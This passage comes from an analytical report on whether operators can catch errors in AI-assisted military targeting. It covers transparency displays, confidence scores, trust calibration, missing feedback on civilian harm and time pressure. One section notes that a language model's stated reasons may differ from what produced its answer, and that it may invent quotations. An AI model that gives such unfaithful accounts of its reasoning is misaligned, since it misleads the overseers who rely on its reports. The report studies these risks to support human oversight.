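However, the model mostly describes the software, and operators also need to know about the evidence. If the software does not check how old an image is, a screen can accurately show the software's goal, reasoning and predictions without showing that the image is ten years old. A list in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) handles this better because it separates uncertainty about the data, which may be old, missing, unreliable or in conflict, from uncertainty about the software's classifications and predictions.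 Software can be almost certain how to classify an image even when the scene has changed since it was taken.

### Reliability figures for combat identification

The simplest addition to a screen is a figure for how often the system is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 with a simulated aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. In such systems, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal, and transponders on friendly helmets reply. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's did. Chan reports that people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it more appropriately and performed better. In 2011, Neyedli and colleagues examined how to show the reliability information on the aid's own display.

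Better performance could mean that people accepted more right answers, rejected more wrong ones, or both. But a single figure for the whole system can only help the operator choose a rejection threshold.

The aid's reliability figure is not enough even for choosing a threshold, because the risk also depends on what share of the soldiers nearby are friendly. Suppose one friendly transponder in five fails to reply. If half of the soldiers nearby are friendly, one in six of those who do not reply is a friend, but if three quarters are friendly, the proportion rises to three in eight. Firing at a soldier who does not reply is then more than twice as likely to kill a friend, although the aid is equally reliable in both cases.

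### Reasoning and predictions on the screen

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested all three levels of Chen's model. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B. Plan B was better about a third of the time because the participants had information that the software lacked, such as a change in the commander's intentions. Adding the software's reasoning to the screen raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, according to figures that the National Academies quote. Adding predictions and their uncertainty raised correct acceptance by only another 2% but correct rejection by another 14%. Participants took no longer and reported no heavier workload.

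This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that a better screen will catch errors. Later experiments have mostly not matched it.

Chan asked 27 civilians to identify vessels off Australia as friendly, neutral or suspect. Software recommended an identity for each vessel based on a drone's sensors, and was right for 70% of them. It was wrong when its recommendation conflicted with the ship's own radar or the identification signal that vessels broadcast, which participants could see elsewhere on the screen. As the display became more transparent, participants accepted more of the right recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones. Each person saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

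In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant factor, such as rain on the route, or miscalculated its effect.

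For half of the missions, a more transparent display showed the calculation in bar graphs, with a symbol for every factor the software had counted. Students could find any error by comparing the graphs with the map, because an overlooked factor had no symbol and a miscalculated one had the wrong number beside it. But they rejected almost exactly the same share of wrong advice with this display as without it.

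| Experiment | What changed on the screen | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasoning added | Up 11% | Up 12% |
| Mercado and colleagues | Predictions and uncertainty added | Up 2% | Up 14% |
| Chan | Reasoning added | 84% to 94% | 83% to 76% (not significant) |
| Chan | Predictions added | 94% to 98% | 76% to 81% (not significant) |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Reasoning and predictions added | 85% to 91% | 72% to 73% (not significant) |

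The figures for Tatasciore and colleagues are for students who saw no confidence labels. These students' sensitivity (d′) improved from about 1.8 to 2.2 with the more transparent display, and sensitivity also improved in Chan's experiment. But people in both experiments also became more willing to accept advice, so they rejected fewer right recommendations but caught no more wrong ones. Based on the average rates of Tatasciore's students, if they had kept rejecting 15% of right recommendations, as they did with the plainer display, they would have caught about 82% of wrong ones with the more transparent display.

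Mercado's final display may have done better because it showed participants the software's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. A note like that gives the operator something specific to check. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

Other experiments with uncrewed vehicles had mixed results. In one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another, by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people did not look closely at the system's explanations when they expected it to be right. This is discouraging for targeting,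 since armed forces will want to field highly reliable systems.

Most of these participants were novices, but Helldin (2014) had defence personnel test a display for classifying targets. Showing them the system's reasoning improved their performance, although they took longer and found the work more demanding. They also said more training with the software would help them decide faster and better.

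### Confidence labels

Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" a 60% chance, and both labels were accurate. Students with labels did no better overall than students without them.

The students did use the labels. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice that came with the lower label and 64% of the wrong advice that came with the higher one. They also accepted more of the right advice when it had the higher label (91% against 87%). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about the same for both labels. So they rejected advice more or less readily from one mission to the next depending on the label, which is reasonable when the label states the odds accurately. The more transparent display did not counteract this,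 although students could have used it to check the recommendations with the higher label.

Confidence labels are dangerous in the rare cases when the software is confident but wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that when the software has missed something or has no access to it, the label will be wrong too. Software that works from an outdated record has this problem.

Pilots in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) seem to have gained more from such information. When dealing with ice on the aircraft, those who saw the decision aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, and some pilots did the opposite of what it recommended. Analysts could rarely use this strategy, because few commanders would want software that issued target recommendations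 with only a 25% chance of being right.

Chan describes research by Riveiro and colleagues (2014) in which people who saw the uncertainty of an identification were more likely to call the target suspect, perhaps because they had the worst case in mind. An armed force that displays uncertainty to protect civilians would have to make clear to operators that an uncertain identification is a reason to look again, not evidence that the person or vessel is hostile.

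### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations can increase trust without giving people a reason to trust. The National Academies cite a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan on the risk that explanations lead to over-reliance, and later research that found the same risk even with explanations that contained no meaningful information. An explanation also seems more credible when it uses a profession's vocabulary and format, whatever its content. This is one reason to be cautious about the Israeli experiment, in which more detail made personnel as willing to approve strikes proposed by a machine as those proposed by an officer.

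An explanation helps an operator catch errors only if she can check it faster than she could work out the answer herself. If checking takes as long, she may as well ignore the explanation. More often, she will accept the advice without checking the explanation or working out the answer, because the explanation sounds adequate.

The bar graphs in the 2024 experiment illustrate the problem. To confirm that the software had counted every factor, a student had to find the relevant symbols on the map, read their values and compare them with the graphs, which is most of the work of choosing a vehicle without help. But the display made the recommendation easier to accept by marking the better vehicle in green on each measure. Correct decisions took about 10.7 seconds with the more transparent display and 11.9 seconds with the plainer one.

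Students had also done 20 practice missions without any software. They took about 14 seconds on each and chose the right vehicle in about 83% of them. Later, when the software recommended the wrong vehicle, they chose the right one 72% or 73% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the practice came first and the missions where the software erred may have been harder. But it suggests that students did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, even when they had the explanation.

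In Chan's experiment, people who correctly rejected wrong advice took about 26 seconds with the plainest display and 33 seconds when the display also showed the software's reasoning. Correctly accepting advice did not take measurably longer. Chan suggests that people may feel they need a stronger argument to overrule the software when they can see its reasoning.

Operators can check some facts about a target in almost no time, such as the date of an image or, if the interface links to the source paragraph, where an intelligence claim came from. A description such as "activity consistent with a command post" takes much longer to check, because the analyst has to look at the activity and consider what else could produce it. Operators cannot check a score from the screen at all. Designers who have room for only a few items should therefore prefer facts that an operator can confirm in seconds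 and that would be different if the recommendation were wrong.

### Judging first

An interface can also withhold the machine's answer until the operator has given her own, so that she doesn't start with a conclusion and look for support. This also produces two separate judgements, which can be combined. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites face recognition research in which combining the judgements of people and algorithms was more accurate than using either alone. In one case, a single trained examiner and an algorithm together made no mistakes.

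An invented example shows what the method could do for targeting. Software misjudges 100 of 1,000 buildings, an analyst working alone misjudges 150, and their errors are independent. Both would be wrong on about 15 buildings, and they would disagree on about 220, which someone could then examine more closely. If the analyst instead saw the software's answers first and caught half of its errors, 50 would get through.

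The benefit of having operators judge first depends on what happens when they disagree with the machine. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, participants judged first but could then switch to the robot's answer without new evidence. Their accuracy still fell by about 20%. An armed force could record the operator's first answer, allow a change only after another look at the evidence, and send remaining disagreements to a second analyst who does not know which answer came from the machine.

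Those participants were less willing to change their minds after judging someone a civilian than after judging someone an enemy. If analysts behave similarly, judging first would protect best against machine errors that put civilians on a target list.

The method takes longer because the analyst does the full job on every case. The students needed about 14 seconds per mission on their own, roughly a third more than with the software and the transparent display. In targeting, the difference would often be hours. Also, if analysts receive only buildings that the software has proposed, they know its answer before they start. To avoid this, they would have to judge some buildings it had not proposed, which adds to the work.

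Analysts will probably dislike having to solve a problem before seeing a solution the machine has already produced. Some may enter a quick guess to get to the machine's answer, and a guess is useless as a second judgement. The procedure would take less effort if it applied only to a random share of cases, or only to those where a mistake would kill the most people.

### Asking a second source

The alternative is to leave the machine's answer on the screen and let the operator consult another source. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) used a task of this kind, in which people searched overhead images for a target and could choose a hint from an automated assistant or a human commander. The assistant answered at once and was right 70% of the time, while the commander took five seconds but was always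 right. Before choosing, people could see facts about the assistant's data, such as its age and how many sensors it came from.

If a wrong hint adds 20 seconds of searching, the assistant's errors add six seconds on average (30% of 20), so the commander is the better choice. The assistant is better if a wrong hint adds less than about 17 seconds. A person could improve on any fixed rule by using the age of the data, taking the assistant's hint when its data were fresh and waiting for the commander when they were old.

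Real second sources take longer than five seconds and are sometimes wrong. They also help only if they draw on different evidence, such as a new satellite image or a call to someone who knows the neighbourhood. The screen could list where each source got its information, so that operators don't mistake three reports based on one informant for three independent confirmations.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which of these designs to buy. In a 2017 experiment by Stowers and colleagues that Chan describes, people made more correct decisions when the display included the software's uncertainty, but they rated the software as less usable than when the display omitted it. They also took longer than with a display of the software's reasoning alone. The students in the 2024 experiment rated the more transparent display higher for trust and usability, although it had not helped them catch any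 more errors in a hundred missions.

### Explanations written by language models

None of the displays in these experiments used a language model. The bar graphs showed the calculation that had actually produced the recommendation, so if the software had overlooked the rain, the rain was missing from the graph. Some early AI systems could explain themselves in a similar way. MYCIN, a program built from explicit rules, could list the rules it had followed to reach a conclusion, according to the National Academies.

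A language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, so the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. Asked why it recommended a vehicle, a model that had ignored rain might still write that it had allowed for it, because good explanations of such choices usually mention the weather. The list of factors would then look complete, and the operator would not see the omission that could have revealed the error.

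A model can also write such explanations fluently in any professional style. The false report about the Chinese ship passed as reliable partly because it followed the standard format, and ChatGPT's flawed suggestions misled even physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. Both cases suggest that readers would often not notice if a model's stated reasons differed from its real ones, though neither tested for such a difference.

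Operators can still use a model's text to find evidence. In the earlier example, a summary of 20 intelligence reports places an enemy commander in a building. Reading all 20 reports at three minutes each takes an hour. If the summary includes the sentence that supports this claim and a link to the report, an operator can check it in perhaps a minute. Ordinary software should copy that sentence from the report, because a model asked to quote can invent a quotation.

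Links do not show what the model left out. If one of the 20 reports says the commander moved away last week and the summary omits it, every link the operator opens will support the claim. A separate search of the reports for the building and the commander's name would be a better check, because it would not depend on the model's summary.

### Two screens for the same building

Imagine that software proposes a building as an enemy headquarters. One version of the screen reads "military, 92%". The other gives no score and shows three entries:

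- Last image examined: May 2017.
- Source of classification: one informant's report, 2012.
- Conflicting entries: a business directory lists a dental clinic at this address (2021).

The score on the first screen might be the share of similar buildings that the software has classified correctly in tests, or only a measure of how closely the picture resembles military buildings in its training data. Neither takes account of what has happened to the building since 2017. An operator can use the score to decide which buildings to examine first, since one at 60% deserves attention before one at 92%, but it doesn't help her distinguish between two buildings that both score 92%.

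| Error | "Military, 92%" | Date, source and conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread a recent image | Exposed only if the score is low | Exposed if the operator opens the image |
| The building has changed use | Hidden | Suggested by the date and the directory entry |
| The original classification was weak | Hidden | Suggested by the single informant |
| A language model misreported a source | Hidden | Exposed if the operator opens the source |
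| An informant lied recently and nothing contradicts him | Hidden | Hidden |
| The contrary evidence is in an unconnected database | Hidden | Hidden, unless the record's age prompts a search |

An invented example shows how much an operator can learn from the image date alone. Of 1,000 buildings that score 92%, the system misclassifies 80. Recent images are missing for 50 of those 80 buildings and for 92 of the 920 it classifies correctly. The classification is therefore wrong for 35% of buildings without a recent image and 3.5% of those with one. By ordering new images for the 142 buildings that lack them, the operator could find up to 50 of the 80 errors. The score alone would give her no reason to choose those 142 buildings over the rest.

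The second screen has to show the date of the evidence, because a "last reviewed" date can hide how old that evidence is. At Minab, a review date would have been more recent than the information behind the entry, because analysts had looked at the building again without correcting the record. An enemy could also exploit the operator's reliance on such details. Lebiere and colleagues point out that an attacker might remove them from the display, or make the software less accurate without changing the display.

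Conflicting entries can also become so common that operators stop reading them. If half of all real headquarters share an address with an old shop listing, a conflict is weak evidence against any one of them. The screen should then start with the conflicts that would change the decision, such as a school, a clinic or a new public entrance, and leave the rest a click away. It could still show a score such as "92%", as long as the operator sees the date and the clinic first.

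## Can operators learn how far to trust the system?

A score of 92% is useful to an operator only if about 92 in 100 recommendations with that score are right in the conditions she faces that day. Software that reached this figure over open ground in clear weather may fall far short of it in snow. Operators therefore need more than trust that matches a system's average performance. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people come to rely on machines, describes two further properties of well-placed trust.

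Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in what the system can do. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when the system's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or situation instead of to the system as a whole. For example, an analyst might trust software to find vehicles but not to tell a fuel tanker from a missile transporter, and might trust it less under heavy cloud.

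Maven's early history shows why trust needs to be specific. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book about the programme by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. When special operators in Somalia began to use Maven's algorithms on drone video, more than half of the detections were wrong. But during one live raid, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. An operator who trusted every detection equally would either have missed that person or believed many false detections. It made more sense to treat each detection as a reason to look and have a person judge what was there.

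A system can also identify a target correctly but give the wrong location. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which also discusses Manson's book, mentions images from Maven's targeting software in Ukraine that were off by as much as 50 metres.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and is right 90% of the time.

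| Conditions | Recommendations | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, open ground | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| Snow or forest | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

An operator has time to examine 200 of them thoroughly. If she knows only the average, she may as well pick them at random, and she will come across about 20 errors. With the figures for each condition, she can pick all 200 from snow or forest and come across 60.

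Average accuracy also changes with conditions. If 800 of the next month's 1,000 recommendations come from snow or forest, overall accuracy falls to 75%, even though the software is the same. An operator who still relies on the old figure will expect 100 errors when there are 250.

How often a label is right also depends on how common real targets are, as with the aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss a similar argument about a war in the Pacific. Some people told Manson that algorithms unable to identify a particular ship would still be good enough in waters that civilian vessels had had time to leave. This argument depends on those vessels actually having left.

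### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Maven's best-known accuracy figures became public in 2024. In tests, it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Its accuracy could drop below 30% in bad conditions.

Accounts disagree about which conditions those were. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) points to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. But according to the account of the 2024 tests, Maven's training images came largely from deserts and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, similarly reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where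 people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Surroundings that differ from the training images therefore seem a better explanation than deserts as such, though a storm may also make a desert differ from those images.

None of these figures should guide anyone's trust in Maven now. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models were not adapted to snow or tanks, and Manson describes American staff gathering new images and having algorithms retrained overnight. The programme kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use there. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but CSIS gives no accuracy figure, and the improvement may be mostly in speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's computer-vision models, lists matching or exceeding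 human performance as an aim in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer result.

The 60% figure would have limited use even if it were current. It seems to measure the share of objects Maven identified, but an operator looking at a yellow box needs to know how often such boxes are right. Classified figures on this may exist. But more than 100,000 people now use the system, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and few of them can have worked alongside its developers as the soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps did.

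### Reliable systems and rare errors

Better software makes it harder for operators to adjust their trust. The review by Lyell and Coiera found that consistently accurate aids led to more automation-bias errors than aids whose accuracy varied. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may be reasonable for clear pictures of tanks, but someone working that fast could easily miss when the pictures stop being clear.

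People also miss rare problems more often than common ones, for instance when searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, as operator B from the worked example shows. When one recommendation in ten was wrong, B caught 71% of the errors and acted as if approving a wrong target were about seven times as bad as losing a right one. Suppose only one in 100 is wrong, while B's ability and view of the harm stay the same. A slightly odd file is now far more likely to be correct, so B needs stronger evidence of an error before rejecting it. In the signal-detection model, the best threshold by B's own weighing of the harm would catch about one of the 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reject about five correct ones.

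B would catch more errors by knowing where they are concentrated. Suppose that eight of the 10 errors fall among 40 recommendations about damaged vehicles in snow, so that one in five of those is wrong. If B knew this, B would catch about seven of the eight, but would also reject about 12 correct recommendations, and would approve nearly everything else. B would catch seven errors instead of one with no improvement in reading images.

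Operators can learn how far to trust a system only if their trust changes when conditions change. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, found signs that it may not. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four uncrewed aircraft. On each mission, participants judged five tracks and had to attack real air-defence emitters and ignore decoys. The tablet gave every track a confidence score, and under the rules a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Some of the scores were misleading. Participants could check them against the readings from each aircraft, and a report after each decision showed whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission.

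Trust averaged 3.8 in missions that began with accurate scores and 2.4 in missions that began with misleading ones. A change in accuracy after the third track made no significant difference. Participants seem to have formed a view of the system early and kept it. The evidence is thin because only two tracks followed each change, so a mission's average mostly reflects the first three. The paper also describes two of the four missions differently in its text and in a table, though the text fits the ratings better.

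In the same experiment, trust started afresh with each new mission, so people who received prompt feedback could tell a good system from a bad one within about 15 minutes. People may differ in how well they do this. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) starts from earlier studies in which a change in an aid's capabilities altered some people's trust a lot and other people's only slightly.

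### Why operators seldom hear about mistakes

The pilots in the simulator soon learned whether they had attacked a decoy, but an analyst who approves a real strike may never learn whether the target was the right one. In a damage assessment, the military checks whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed, but rubble can look much the same whether the building was a headquarters or a house. In a civilian-harm assessment, it judges whether a report of dead or injured civilians is credible. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of these assessments by the US military and says none of them covers the technology used to select the target.

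The missing feedback can distort trust badly. Operator A in the worked example approved 915 recommendations, of which 60 were wrong. If later assessments revealed only three of those errors, A would think that about one approval in 300 was a mistake, when the true figure was one in 15.

Rejected recommendations leave even less evidence, because nobody strikes the site or has much reason to check later what was there. The exception is a launcher that fires after an operator has spared it. Operators may therefore hear more about enemies they spared than about civilians killed in strikes they approved, which may make them more willing to accept whatever the system recommends.

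A strike in Iraq shows how little the records may contain. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and sent his family a letter of condolence.

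Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars considers the two statements contradictory. Both could be true if investigators found no mention of AI in files that did not routinely mention it, but the first would then be very weak evidence that AI was not used.

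None of this shows that an algorithm made a mistake. The car may have been a valid target and al-Rawi a bystander whom nobody saw. But if the command cannot tell whether Maven contributed to the strike, the analysts who used Maven that night cannot learn from the strike how far to trust the system.

Operators could draw the wrong lesson even from a good record of Maven's detections. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, named Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second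 review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but people drew the wrong conclusion from it, and the attack would still count as a success in a tally of correct detections.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the system reduced it. The number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed, so the rise does not show that Maven caused the harm. A fair test would compare strikes that relied on Maven with strikes that did not. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that relied on it remains classified.

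### Ways to improve trust, and what researchers have tested

Five remedies would each supply something that operators now lack. Researchers have tested parts of some of them, mostly in simulations.

| Remedy | What operators would gain | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured by condition | A reason to check more where the system is weak | An overall figure helped in combat-identification experiments; apparently no test of figures by condition in targeting |
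| Calibrated confidence scores | An estimate for each recommendation | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Seeded errors during live work | Prompt feedback, and errors often enough to stay alert | The Berlin experiments planted failures in simulated work, not in real targeting |
| Logs of AI use | Later feedback that someone can trace to a particular recommendation | Apparently none on operators' trust |
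| Live measurement of trust | A prompt when trust seems too high or too low | Scielzo and Lin tested the measurement but not the prompts |

Measuring accuracy by condition takes a lot of labelled images. If a system is right about 80% of the time, testers need roughly 250 images to measure that to within five percentage points. Four kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and 10 types of target make 160 combinations, which would take about 40,000 images, while training a single algorithm may take 10,000. Testers would also have to repeat the work whenever developers retrained the model, and in Ukraine developers did that overnight. An armed force could start with the combinations in which an error would do the most harm, and mark the rest on the screen as untested. That label would help with cases few testers would have thought to include, such as the Russian tanks with their turrets blown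 off that gave Maven's algorithms trouble.

NGA has begun to accredit models for analysing images and maps. Its director said that accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and testing, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*. By 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them within Maven, and had adopted a standard model card, a short description of a model, as MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports. Accreditation may show that a model was tested properly, but operators still need test results for the conditions they work in.

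A confidence score is calibrated if recommendations that score 80% are right 80% of the time. Scores also need resolution, which means that right recommendations tend to score higher than wrong ones. If a system was right nine times in ten and scored every recommendation at 90%, its scores would be calibrated but would not help operators decide which recommendations to check. Scores can also lose their calibration in a new place, because it depends on the images developers used to set them. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, participants identified tracks much less accurately in missions where the scores were misleading from the start, even though they could have opened the underlying readings. Some may have been following instructions more than trusting the system, because the rules told them to treat high scores as recommendations.

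Seeded errors would address both rarity and the lack of feedback. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether he caught it. Suppose supervisors add 20 wrong recommendations to the 1,000 that B reviews, 10 of which are already wrong. If B responds to the higher error rate only by lowering the threshold for rejecting a recommendation, B would catch about three of the 10 real errors instead of one, but would also reject about 35 right recommendations instead of five. The larger benefit may be that B learns what the errors look like and supervisors can measure B's sensitivity. To test for errors like the one at Minab, supervisors could use real records that they know are outdated. They would have to withdraw each seeded case as soon as the operator had decided, so that it could never reach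 a strike list.

Logs are the cheapest remedy, and the others partly depend on them. A useful log would record the model version, its label and score, the conditions, and whether the operator opened the evidence before deciding. According to Airwars, NGA already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If the strike file had included such a notice with each detection, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

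A log still does not show which recommendations were wrong. To find out, an armed force could have analysts re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected recommendations some weeks later, without telling them what the system had recommended. The sample has to be random because complaints reach the military far more easily from some places than from others. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about three errors, which is enough for a rough overall error rate but far too few to compare the rates in snow and forest.

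Measuring trust live is the most ambitious of the five. Scielzo and Lin work for the training company CAE, which paid for their study. They hope that interfaces will one day show pilots more information when they trust the system too much. The live ratings rose and fell with the system's accuracy but were not significantly related to participants' performance, although Scielzo and Lin claim in the paper's discussion that they were. Answers to a questionnaire after each mission correlated with performance, but perhaps only because both improved when the scores were accurate. The researchers also tried heart rate as a measure, but lost much of the data because the simulator's metal shell blocked the signal.

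Even with better sensors, software could use a trust rating only if it also had a good estimate of its own current accuracy, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is too high for a system that is failing and about right for one that is working well. Software with such an estimate could display it instead of asking a pilot in combat to rate her trust every 45 seconds.

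## Is there time to check?

An operator who knows that software fails in snow, and whose screen warns her that an image is old, still needs time to look for a better one. Critics of fast targeting expect the speed of the work and the number of targets to cancel the gains from training, displays and well-judged trust. Its supporters reply that software takes over the clerical work and frees people for the cases that need them. Much depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check targets or to process more of them.

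### Minutes per target

The average time available to review a recommendation is the reviewers' total hours of reviewing divided by the number of recommendations. Suppose 20 reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours. The 20 is an assumption and does not describe any headquarters in the Iran war. If all 20 reviewers worked the full 24 hours without a break and only one person reviewed each target, they would have 480 hours in total, or about 29 minutes per target.

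If each person reviews targets for six hours a day instead of 24, to leave time for sleep, briefings and other duties, the average time per target falls to about seven minutes. If three people also have to examine each target separately, each has less than two and a half minutes for it.

| Recommendations per day | 24 hours each, one reviewer per target | Six hours each, one reviewer per target | Six hours each, three reviewers per target |
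|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 hours | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 6 minutes | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |

An essay in War on the Rocks gives a much lower figure for the Iran war, about 86 seconds per decision for 1,000 strikes in a day. The figure is 24 hours divided by 1,000, so it assumes that decisions are made one at a time. That fits a single commander who approves every strike, but not a staff working in parallel. Neither calculation measures how long anyone spent on those targets, because staff had begun reviewing them before the first day.

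Averages also don't show when recommendations arrive in bursts. If a check takes 20 minutes, 20 reviewers can finish 60 checks in an hour. If 100 recommendations arrive in that hour, 40 will still be unchecked at the end, and the reviewers will feel rushed even if the rest of the day is quiet.

The time needed depends on the check, and a new image may take hours to arrive. The XVIII Airborne Corps needed up to two hours to review a sensitive target in its 2023 exercise. If one person reviewed each target for two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours of work, or about 333 reviewers working six hours each.

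### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best evidence that software saves labour comes from the same corps. Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders now hope that units can make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

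Using 20 people instead of 2,000 is a hundredfold cut in staff, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. If the two cells handled similar numbers of targets at a similar pace, the smaller cell put about a hundredth as much human work into each target.

Much of the work Maven removed was probably clerical. Without it, staff collect the data, seek permission and match munitions by hand, and Probasco points out that this process can also produce errors. But some of the 2,000 people may also have noticed mistakes while handling the files. The comparison comes from exercises and is about efficiency, which is also how the corps's commander judged the project's progress. It doesn't show whether the smaller cell would catch as many wrong targets.

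Suppose an analyst spends 30 minutes on each target, with 20 minutes for copying coordinates and filling in forms and 10 for checking. If software cuts the clerical work to one minute, the analyst can either spend 29 minutes checking each target or keep checking for 10 minutes and get through almost three times as many targets.

### What time pressure does to reliance on a machine

Experiments give some support to the fear that hurried people rely on the machine, though less than critics often suggest. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. In their second experiment, only some of the 316 participants had timers on the screen. When the AI's recommendation came first, people under time pressure took 41 seconds per puzzle instead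 of 76 and followed wrong advice much more often. When they had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase in following wrong advice was small enough to be chance.

The same experiment also provides evidence for showing AI recommendations when time is short. Time pressure cut accuracy from 66% to 51% when people worked without an AI, but only from 77% to 74% when they saw a recommendation first, because they still benefited from correct advice.

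In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people seven reasoning questions that tempt most readers towards a wrong answer. For most of the questions, participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers in 72.3% of cases with a 30-second limit and 74.6% without. An opinion article by Gupta (2026), *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, incorrectly reports that the limit in this study "roughly tripled the odds" that users would surrender to a faulty AI.

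The time limit did harm in other ways. When the chatbot was available, people answered 39% of questions correctly with the limit and 52% without it, though Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong. People who consulted the chatbot also followed fewer of its right answers (67% with the limit, 80% without), perhaps because some ran out of time. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 0.2 without the limit and slightly below zero with it, which means they could barely tell good advice from bad even with unlimited time.

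In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and also followed slightly more of its right ones. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. But it suggests that extra time helps little if operators have no reason to use it and never hear about their mistakes.

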